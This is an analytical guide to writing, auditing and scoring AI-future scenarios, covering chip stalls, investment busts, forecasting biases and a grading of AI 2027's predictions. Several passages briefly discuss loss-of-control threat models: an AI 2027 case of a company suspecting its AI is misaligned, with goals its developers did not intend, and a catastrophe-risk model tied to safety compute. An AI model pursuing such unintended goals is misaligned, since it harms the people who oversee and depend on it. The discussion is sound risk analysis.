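*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into tasks of different complexity, with machines taking over more complex tasks as technology advances. Investment in machines and buildings raises wages by making workers more productive, while automation lowers them by making more workers compete for fewer tasks. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If the complexity of human work has a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it, and they may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. In one scenario, AI can do every human task within 20 years, and in another, within five.

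A chip stall could move the economy from something like the five-year scenario towards the 20-year one. Suppose, for example, that AI needs a million times as much effective compute to do all human work, and that algorithms keep improving threefold a year. If compute stopped growing completely, the wait would lengthen from about 5.5 years to 12.6. Workers would have more time to retrain and companies more time to invest, but the delay wouldn't prevent the collapse if the complexity of human work is limited.

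The cost of inference also sets a rough ceiling on wages for any job AI can do, because an employer won't pay a worker much more than the equivalent AI would cost. Suppose the chips and electricity for that AI cost $200,000 a year. After ten years of chips improving by 49% a year, they would cost about $3,700. If chips stall and the cost falls by only 60%, they would cost $80,000. Better software would lower both figures, but people could keep many jobs for much longer if chips stall. Scarce computing power also tends to go to the most profitable work first, so some people would keep tasks that AI could do well.

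Even so, a writer should let job losses continue after chips stop improving. Employers could spend years reorganising work around agents as good as those OpenAI already uses for its own research, so job losses could keep growing through the early 2030s even if AI hardly improved.

### A collapse in AI investment

If investors lose confidence, the economic effects could arrive long before any delay in AI's abilities is visible. Spending on AI infrastructure is now about 1% of world output, so if it fell by half in a year, that would directly reduce demand by about 0.5% of world output. Taiwan and other places that make chips and memory would be hit much harder, as would lenders that accepted chips as collateral. Some workers could lose their jobs because AI failed commercially in the same years that others lost theirs because AI replaced them, and analysts could not separate the two causes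 using employment figures alone.

The chips would still work after their owners went bankrupt, and new owners who bought them cheaply could charge less for inference. If the collapse halved the price of inference, the agent in the earlier example would become as cheap as a worker in about 2.7 years instead of 3.9, even without better chips. An investment bust could therefore delay frontier consequences while bringing some diffusion consequences forward.

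A bust could also hurt safety research, which brings in little revenue. In Gan's model, a developer that gives no compute to safety research learns half as fast as usual. If it stopped giving compute to safety research at the start of the takeoff and its total compute didn't grow, the risk of catastrophe under the model's equations would be about 95%, compared with 63% if it kept the usual 5% share. The exact figures depend on a very pessimistic calibration, but they suggest that a writer should decide what happens to safety budgets in a bust before treating the delay as good news.

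### Direction of each shift

The table compares a world where chips stall around 2030 with one where they keep improving. The confidence levels are rough judgements about the direction of the shift, not its size.

| Consequence | Main driver | Direction of shift | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | New capability | Later, but safer only if safety research works | Medium on timing, low on safety |
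| New kinds of weapons | New capability | Later | Medium |
| Full automation of AI research | Research compute, AI's own contribution | Later, unless AI does most research before the stall | Low |
| Attacks with open models | Copying and downloads | Little change for existing abilities | Medium |
| Mass persuasion | Existing models, price of inference | Slightly later | Medium |
| Job losses | Price of inference, speed of adoption | Later, especially for low-paid work | Medium |
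| Wage collapse from full automation | New capability, investment | Later, if it happens at all | Low |
| More countries and companies at the frontier | Slower progress by leading chip makers | Sooner | High |
| Sudden progress from a hardware overhang | Chips in use when a new algorithm arrives | Smaller jump | Medium |
| Collapse in AI investment | Gap between revenue and expectations | Sooner | Medium |

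## Checking a draft and attaching probabilities

### The input audit

After finishing a draft, the writer should check again that no year uses more chips, electricity, money or data than the world could supply. Details change during writing, and a growth rate that is feasible for two years may be impossible over six.

The inputs to version 1 of the worked scenario, in which chips stall while spending keeps growing, included a limit on electricity but none on data. The table shows an audit of this version, comparing the leading developer's needs with the likely supply.

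| | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's compute spending | $225 billion | $506 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Share of world spending on accelerators | 18% | 33% | 61% |
| Share of world data-centre power | 11% | 17% | 27% |
| Training text available per parameter | 44 tokens | 13 tokens | 6 tokens |

The second row assumes that 60% of compute spending pays for servers, Epoch AI's figure for a large data centre. World totals follow the forecasts of SemiAnalysis and the International Energy Agency, extended to 2032 at the same growth rates. The last row assumes 800 trillion tokens, half of them synthetic. It also assumes that the largest training run grew 4.2-fold a year from 2024 to 2026 and then grows in line with the developer's total compute.

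The draft passes the electricity check, but its spending conflicts with SemiAnalysis's forecast, because a single developer would be buying most of the world's accelerators in 2032. For that developer's share to stay at a third, the world would have to spend about $2 trillion on accelerators that year, almost twice the forecast. Version 1 assumes a continuing boom, so it may exceed a forecast that expects the boom to fade, but the writer should say so and explain where the money comes from. The audit should also include rivals, because if a second developer were half as large, the two would need over 90% of the accelerators in the forecast.

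Data is a more serious problem, because the supply falls below the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter around the end of 2029. From then on, the developer would have to rely on tasks that software can check. The writer could keep autumn 2032 as the date for year-long projects in programming and similar work, and give legal or political projects a later date.

### Scenario scrutiny

A scenario can respect every limit and still be unconvincing because the people in it ignore their own interests. To test for this, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone who recommends a policy try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The writer should repeatedly ask "what happens next?" and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what serves it best, given what the others are doing.

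The team found a flaw in its own draft this way. In a scenario about what the US government should do, it wanted the US and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. But a robust agreement would need technology to verify compliance, and much of that technology did not exist yet. The team therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This also changed the team's real-world recommendations, since verification research now had to come first.

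Asking what happens next can also show that a policy misses the main problem. In *AI 2027*, a company suspects that its best AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can keep using the AI and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and lose the lead. The AI Futures Project doubts that a law making AI companies liable for harm would change much at that point, though it accepts that liability could help with other dangers, such as misuse.

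Version 1 of the worked scenario also has a step that looks weak under the equilibrium test. Chips stop improving in 2030, but Washington doesn't start limiting China's purchases of chipmaking machines and spare parts until 2032. China would have had two years to see the restriction coming and good reason to stockpile. The writer should either have Washington act sooner or give China a large stock of parts, which would make the restriction much less effective.

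One reader of the post objected that national leaders often act on ego or whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. The test doesn't require governments to be perfectly rational, though the objection is a fair warning against treating them that way. AI Futures Project accepts that actors may miss opportunities through ignorance or poor coordination, as long as the scenario explains why. For example, a president can reject a good deal because of an insult if the scenario includes the insult.

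A policy that passes the test still has to work in a contrasting set of scenarios. For a policy meant to help only a little, AI Futures Project suggests asking how far the writer had to depart from the most likely future before the policy made any difference.

### Tabletop exercises and outside critics

A writer who decides what every government and company does tends to have them act in ways that suit the plot. In a tabletop exercise, different people play these actors and choose their moves as the story unfolds. AI Futures Project, which runs such exercises, says the resulting scenario is roughly in equilibrium because each player pursues the goals of one role.

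To test the worked scenario, an organiser could set the start of the game in January 2030, just after Nvidia has announced a chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much. Players might represent Nvidia, the leading developer, its lenders, and the American and Chinese governments. They should know the limits on chips and electricity but not the rest of the draft. If the player representing Nvidia cuts prices at once, the writer has to reconsider a draft in which prices stay high for years. A single session is weak evidence, though, because another group might act differently, and players may know little about the pressures on a real chip company or lender.

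Outside critics can find mistakes that the players share with the writer. Several experts who each check one part will probably find more of them than a single general reader. Useful critics also ask "what if" questions. For example, AI Futures Project suggests asking what happens if AI is much harder to align than expected, or if progress is slow enough for China to build its own supply of chips. The second question is especially relevant to a scenario in which hardware progress stalls.

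Experts are less reliable at predicting how AI will affect people whose lives are unlike their own. *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2024) therefore asks ordinary users and members of marginalised groups to write scenarios. Participants first learn what the technology can do and what makes a good story, then write about its future effects and how to prevent the bad ones. Researchers sort the stories by theme and look for effects that experts have missed. The method can be expensive, because participants need to be paid and the analysis takes time. A biased introduction to the technology will also produce biased stories. But the method could show, for example, how people would cope if their employer could afford AI agents only for the best-paid staff.

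### Why detailed stories seem likely

These checks can make a scenario more plausible, but a plausible scenario can still be very unlikely. Even if each of ten steps has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

For the whole story to have a 90% chance, each step would need a chance of about 99%, and few claims about AI in the 2030s warrant that much confidence.

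Adding a condition can never make an event more probable, because every future in which both *A* and *B* happen is also a future in which *A* happens. Yet people tend to find a story more likely as it gains detail. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this error the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people in their study ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", because the longer description sounds more like Linda.

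In 1982 they also asked 245 students to forecast disasters in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average (geometric mean) was 2.2%. The others estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing a flood that deadly, and their average was 3.1%. A similar experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, produced the same mistake. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another gave a 0.47% chance that a Russian invasion of Poland would be followed by the same suspension.

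*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on GreaterWrong, points out that each group saw only one of the two statements, so the result can't be explained by people reading "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

Tversky and Kahneman think the error arises because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. An invasion would make a diplomatic break quite likely, and this high probability raises people's estimate that both events will happen. People are especially prone to this error with scenarios because good scenarios explain causes. For example, "Nvidia loses half its revenue in 2031" may seem far-fetched, while "chips stop improving, buyers keep their old ones, and Nvidia loses half its revenue in 2031" may seem reasonable.

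Stories are also biased towards plans that succeed, because each step of the plan is likely to work and each way it could fail is unlikely. Together, though, the many possible failures can be more likely than success. In the ten-step story, each step has a 10% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is 65%.

The writer is probably more prone than the reader to the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate events as more likely when they are easy to imagine. Someone who has spent months on one future can picture it clearly but has only a vague idea of the alternatives. The AI Futures Project warns that writers can also become more confident while still confused about parts of the story they glossed over.

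Tversky and Kahneman found that people commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when asked for numbers of cases instead of probabilities. A writer could therefore imagine 1,000 possible futures and estimate how many include a stall in chip progress by 2031. The writer could then estimate how many of those futures also include a stall in AI spending, a number that can't be larger than the first because it counts only some or all of the same futures.

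### Do scenarios improve judgment?

Researchers have rarely tested whether working with scenarios helps people think about the future. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on managerial judgment, all with students. Two of them measured confidence and reached opposite results.

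In *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), business students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares. They became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges than before. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology students for 50-year forecasts of matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. The students who read scenarios were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker's study had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges for other reasons, such as having thought about the question for longer. His students also knew more about their subject than the psychology students did about theirs, which may explain part of the difference.

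Schoemaker ran two further experiments on whether people's beliefs were consistent with one another. He concluded that scenarios seem to work by using one bias to counter another. Someone who is too sure of a single future reads a vivid story about a different one, gives it too much credit because of its detail, and ends up less overconfident. But the two errors may not be the same size, so they may not cancel out.

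In an experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the correction went much too far (Econlib, 2006). Tetlock asked political experts to imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Each expert's probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average total for the Canadian outcomes was 158%. The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that did not happen. The effect was largest among specialists Tetlock calls "foxes", who are open-minded and usually forecast better. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, dismissed the strange possibilities.

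An expert whose probabilities add up to 158% can divide each of them by 1.58, which turns a 40% estimate into about 25%. This corrects the total, but the estimates will still be wrong if some stories were more vivid than others.

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts making real decisions in workshops for American transport agencies, which had to choose roads, ports and other projects for the next 30 years. The participants included company heads, transport executives and government planners. In the first two workshops, each expert judged the projects beforehand, after a morning spent on one scenario, and again after discussing all the scenarios.

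The scenarios in the second workshop changed almost 70% of 285 judgments by the end of the day, but average confidence only rose from 0.811 to 0.814. Judgments mostly shifted towards the scenario the expert had just read. When a project had turned out to be useful in that scenario, 63% of the changed judgments became more favourable, compared with 47% across all projects. On average, experts who had been certain beforehand changed their judgments about half as often as the others. A writer who publishes only one scenario should therefore expect it to influence readers' decisions, even with a warning that it is improbable.

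The third workshop measured how much flexibility experts wanted. The share of answers that favoured committing to specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, and support for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. This shift is encouraging, since a flexible plan suits an uncertain future, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the 351 answers came from only 27 people and the statistical test treated the answers as independent. The workshops also had no control groups, and nobody yet knows whether the new choices were better.

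*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) provides evidence on how training affects accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and draw decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates.

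Both kinds of training helped, and probability training helped more. The team scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). For people working alone, the average score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. The scenario course also warned people not to expect too much change or let their probabilities add up to more than 100%, which may explain why they avoided the errors of Tetlock's experts. The questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts for 2035.

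The experiments give good reason to calculate probabilities separately from the story. None of them shows that reading or writing scenarios, without training in probability, makes long-range forecasts more accurate.

### Wider attention

Scenarios can be useful even if they don't improve forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman call them highly misleading as a main tool for assigning probabilities, but accept that they can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. A planner who had never considered a chip stall might learn from Version 2 that lenders who accept chips as collateral could lose money even though AI keeps working.

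An unlikely scenario can also justify preparation. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a chip stall that would cost a lender $10 billion, and a $50 million change to its contracts would halve the loss. The change saves $250 million on average, five times its cost. The lender needs only a rough probability, because the change is worth making at any figure above 1%.

Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with AI risk, recommends scenarios partly because forecasts about AI have been unreliable. It cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament in which forecasts on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament on existential risks, AI experts and successful general forecasters debated for months and still disagreed about the danger from AI. But unreliable forecasts don't make all scenarios equally worthy of attention, and an organisation that can prepare for only two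 still has to choose which two.

### Forecast questions and conditional forecasts

Scoblic and Tetlock recommend combining the methods by drawing forecast questions from scenarios. The writer looks for events that would happen in one scenario but not another, then asks forecasters how likely each event is. A good question has a date, a threshold and a source that will settle it. For example, "Will the leading developer spend at least 30% more on compute in 2030 than in 2029, according to Epoch AI?" would help distinguish Versions 1 and 2 of the worked scenario, while "Will AI spending slow down?" is too vague.

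Before asking about details, the writer should divide 100% among all the broad outcomes, including those without a story. Suppose there is a 25% chance that chips stall around 2030 and, independently, a 40% chance that AI does most AI research by then. If chips stall without such AI, suppose there is a 60% chance that spending keeps growing.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep improving | 0.75 | 75% |
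| Version 1: chips stall, spending grows | 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 9% |
| Version 2: chips and spending stall | 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 6% |
| Version 3: chips stall after AI does most AI research | 0.25 × 0.4 | 10% |

These figures cover only the outlines. Version 1 as written, with its restrictions on spare parts and its price cuts from 2033, has a probability much lower than 9%. Probabilities belong in notes beside the story because they are awkward to read in the story itself. If a sentence gave a government a 38% chance of taking over the AI companies, the next sentence would still have to follow one outcome.

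Answers to the forecast questions then change the shares. Suppose the question about 30% growth in spending has a 90% chance of a "yes" in Version 1 and a 10% chance in Version 2. If chips have stalled and AI does not yet do most AI research, Version 1 starts with a 60% chance. After a "yes", its chance is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%

If a question is about equally likely to get a "yes" in both versions, it would barely change the figure, however interesting the event.

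Conditional forecasts are better for estimating what a limit would do. The tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied included some, with two possible conditions and two outcomes. A writer could ask how likely AI is to complete year-long projects by the end of 2032 if price-performance rises by less than 10% between 2029 and 2031, and how likely if it rises by more. A forecaster who answers 40% and 55% expects a chip stall to make this less likely, while one who answers 50% to both expects it to make no difference.

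The gap between the two answers may not be due only to chips. A war over Taiwan could both stop chip progress and make investors abandon AI, so forecasters who had that in mind would give a low figure for the stalled case even if they thought hardware mattered little. The writer can reduce this problem by naming the cause of the stall in the question, for instance that TSMC's factories are running normally but its new chips cost more per transistor. Only one of the two conditions can come true, so nobody can score the other forecast. It helps to ask the same forecasters about several smaller conditions that will be settled sooner, such as whether TSMC's A14 process enters production in 2028, and see how well they do.

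## Scoring a scenario against events

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided that the forecast had clearly failed. When she checked, she found the result more ambiguous, as she explains in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Most sentences in a scenario are vaguer than this forecast, so the writer has to restate them more precisely before anyone can score them.

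### Restating the claims

A claim needs to be as precise as a forecast question. The table gives the quantity, threshold, date and source for three claims from the worked scenario.

| Claim | Quantity | Threshold | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer spends $225 billion on compute in 2028 | Largest yearly compute spending by one developer | $180 billion to $270 billion | End of 2028 | Epoch AI's estimates |
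| TSMC starts production with A14 | Volume production | Started | End of 2028 | TSMC's quarterly results |
| AI completes month-long projects | Success rate on research tasks that take a person 167 hours | 50% | End of August 2029 | OpenAI's internal data |

OpenAI may no longer publish its success rates in 2029, so the third claim also needs a second source. No source could settle some claims, such as the claim that few people outside the industry noticed that transistors had become more expensive. The writer should leave that sentence unscored.

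Distant claims also need earlier ones that lead up to them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines a loosely worded prediction by Anthropic more precisely and describes what would have to happen first for it to come true.

The writer should fix the scoring rule in advance, because the rule affects the score. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

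It also helps to record how likely the writer thought each claim was. Lifland told AXRP that his team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs develop in *AI 2027*. If real AIs turn out to have different goals, that will be only weak evidence against the team's judgement.

### The pace multiplier

A claim that comes true late can still show that the writer understood what was happening. The pace multiplier measures how late or early it was:

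pace multiplier = time the scenario allowed / time it really took

In *AI 2027*, which AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI company valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April and $500 billion in October. Dividing the two months in the scenario by the six months the rise took gives a multiplier of about 0.33. A multiplier above 1 would mean that events were ahead of the scenario. A single valuation is a poor guide to AI progress because it jumps whenever investors buy shares.

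If the multiplier is based on many claims, the writer can divide the scenario's remaining time by it to get new dates. At a multiplier of 0.5, an event due in 20 months would take 40.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

The table compares some claims in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, with what happened. Most of the verdicts come from *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which Kokotajlo reviewed the essay.

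| Claim | Predicted for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue repays training costs within about a year | 2023 | Right |
| The US and China fight over chip restrictions | 2024 | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2024 | About nine times too low, by CFG's figure |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong, the shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate political camps | 2024 to 2026 | Mostly wrong |
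| Developers make models work for longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Largely right |
| AI agents learn partly by playing games such as Diplomacy | 2025 | Right about agents, wrong about games |
| AI assistants become widely useful | 2026 | Right, in Kokotajlo's view |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | 2026 | Too low, according to Kokotajlo, who puts it in the billions |

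In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reviewer scored 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. With an addition error in the totals corrected, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. That is 54% right, or 67% with half credit for the middle group. The share that were right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The reviewer also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), a scale on which a writer can't score well just by predicting the obvious. Every wrong claim was rated at least 3.

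The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The reviewer considered the figure of 5 × 10²⁵ operations one of the essay's most impressive predictions, even though the largest run was far bigger by CFG's figure. The reviewer was also impressed by the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier counted it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. If Kokotajlo had defined "substantially bigger" in 2021 and named a source, the reviewer and Collier would have had much less to disagree about.

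For a scenario about hardware, the mistaken prediction about chip factories matters most. According to the reviewer, seven new chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo accepts that he overestimated how quickly companies could build factories and how much AI would help design chips.

The miss on propaganda is harder to explain. Kokotajlo suggests that technology companies became less willing to police political speech, which removed the reason for their opponents to build a separate internet. But he also thinks the propaganda could be as widespread as he predicted without anyone noticing. He had not said how to measure it, so the claim may never get a firm score.

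A good record on this essay is only partial evidence that *AI 2027* will prove accurate. When a reader, Thane (2025), asked how speculative the two felt, Kokotajlo replied that *AI 2027* felt more speculative. The 2021 essay followed fairly ordinary growth in AI's abilities, while *AI 2027* continues into an intelligence explosion. He also recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had found the 2021 essay about right, so its predictions were less surprising to insiders than to everyone else.

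### *AI 2027* in its first year

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
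| Growth of the 80% time horizon | The scenario's pace | 1.04 or 0.66 times that pace |
| Leading US developer's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The time horizon has two results because a graph the team had published contained an error. The time horizon grew slightly faster than in the team's model but much more slowly than on the graph.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The team averaged within each category first, which gave a result between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which had mostly kept pace, and the team didn't want compute to count for so much. Averaging by category is sensible, but the choice of method shifts the projected dates. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over all programming at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 58% of the predicted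 pace, this would happen in about April 2028, and at 84% in about May 2027.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, and its estimate moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A preliminary count in July 2026 put the pace at about 75%. At that pace, without the allowance for slower growth, the takeoff would run from August 2027 to December 2028.

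The period covered was also short, running only from April to December 2025, so misjudging AI progress by one month would change the multiplier by about 11 percentage points. That alone could move the start of the takeoff from the end of 2027 to the summer of 2027 or 2028.

A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, not what AI could do in the real world. The speed-up that AI gave to AI research, probably the most important number in the scenario, stood at only 17% of the prediction. AI Futures Project replied that its estimate for early 2025, made before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, had been too high. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year, which put AI most of a year behind on this measure.

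Forecasters who did not write a scenario made similar errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews an AI Digest survey. According to AI Futures Project, the respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. The scenario's plot therefore probably contributed little to its errors on these two measures.

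### Criticism of the timelines model

Scoring claims doesn't show whether the model behind them was good, because a bad model can produce a correct date by luck. In 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous writer, wrote the most detailed criticism of the original *AI 2027* timelines model. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, much of that criticism concerned the assumption that the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling easier than the last.

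Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after three years and four months. That date is the same whether today's measured time horizon is one minute or one day.

titotal argued that the team had no good justification for this curve, that its supposedly exponential alternative was not really exponential, and that the model left out many important variables. thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised the critique and noted that titotal had shared the code and given the team a chance to respond.

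The team acknowledged several mistakes in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* and paid titotal $500, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. It later conceded that the corrections might move its median date significantly. The replacement model of December 2025 gave much later dates but kept the assumption that doublings get easier, which Kwa later objected to.

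*The practical value of flawed models* defends using such models, although its author set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. Using a disputed model this way is helpful because it shows how much the predicted date depends on the disputed assumption.

### The November 2026 revision

Critics had called the team's dates too early, but a year later new evidence suggested that its revised model underestimated the pace of progress. From METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. *AI 2027* doesn't reach this speedup until five months later.

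In the scenario, AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. The 1.7-fold figure covers all progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs, so the two aren't directly comparable. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and algorithms normally improve threefold a year, speeding up algorithmic progress 1.9-fold speeds up overall progress only about 1.4-fold. An overall speed-up of 1.7 would require algorithms to progress about 2.6 times as fast as usual.

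AI can be five months ahead on this measure even though it was behind on the earlier count, because a developer can be behind schedule and still be progressing faster than the schedule requires. The grading for 2025 averaged many measures across the industry and showed how far AI had come, whereas the November figure shows how fast one company was progressing, including its unreleased models.

The size of the change is suspicious, though. AI's contribution to research was estimated to be most of a year behind the scenario at the end of 2025 and five months ahead of it in November 2026, so it would have had to advance through about two years of the scenario in 11 months. Part of the jump may be real, but the two estimates rest on different evidence, mainly studies and surveys of programmers for 2025 and trends in test scores for 2026.

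The lead could also disappear if METR's figure is somewhat too high. METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3. In that case, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 and progress would be behind the scenario. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range. Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). On a different measure, Naam finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* projected.

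### What the surprise says about the model

In August 2026 the team had forecast this speed-up. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of an AI speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Others were surprised too. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

A forecast of 4% can come true without the model being wrong, but the model should lose credit to any rival that gave the event a higher chance. Suppose a writer had 80% confidence in the August model and 20% in an alternative that gave the speed-up a 20% chance. The writer's confidence in the August model should then fall to

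(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 44%

It should fall less if the speed-up itself is in doubt, as it is here.

The team first tried keeping the model and discarding every simulated future that didn't match the new figure. In those that remained, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. But in the median case, AI could already choose and interpret experiments as well as a median human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the evaluations designed by AI were useful. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

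Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The team used several methods and judged 2027 likely, while thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance somewhat below 50%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no strong conclusion. Until they find it, the new dates depend more on the latest trend than on an understanding of why progress sped up.

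### When to change the dates and when to change the story

In the AI Futures Project's method, the writer first checks whether events are roughly following the scenario or going in a different direction. If they are following it, the writer measures their pace and adjusts the remaining dates to match. This works when events come in the expected order and for the expected reasons.

Dates that don't depend on AI, such as elections, stay fixed. In the worked scenario, AI completes month-long projects in August 2029, 31 months after the start. If this actually happened in December 2030, after 47 months, the multiplier would be about 0.66. Dividing all the later intervals by 0.66 would also postpone the end of chip progress, which depends on TSMC's technology. The writer should leave that date at the end of 2029 and run the equations again.

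Sometimes a single input is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and price-performance but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the expected rate gives a gain of less than 4-fold, and the real rate gives 243-fold. Checking only their hardware forecasts would have given them a high score and hidden the reason their dates were too late. In a case like this, the writer can correct the input and recalculate, as long as the links between inputs and abilities still look right.

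A writer needs a new causal story when a prediction comes true for a different reason than expected and later events in the scenario depend on the reason. Kokotajlo expected agents to emerge from training language models on games, but developers trained the models on mathematics, programming and web research. Agents trained this way should be best at work that software can check. A writer who changed the date but still had the agents train on games would probably give them the wrong strengths.

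The story also needs to change when a predicted cause occurs without its predicted effect. AI became good enough for mass propaganda, as in *What 2026 Looks Like*, but the expected political split didn't follow, and moving the split to 2030 would only hide the problem. Similarly, if a developer's compute stayed flat from 2030 while its time horizon kept doubling every four months, changing the dates would not fix Versions 1 and 2, because both assume that better algorithms require more experiments. The writer would have to start again from Version 3.
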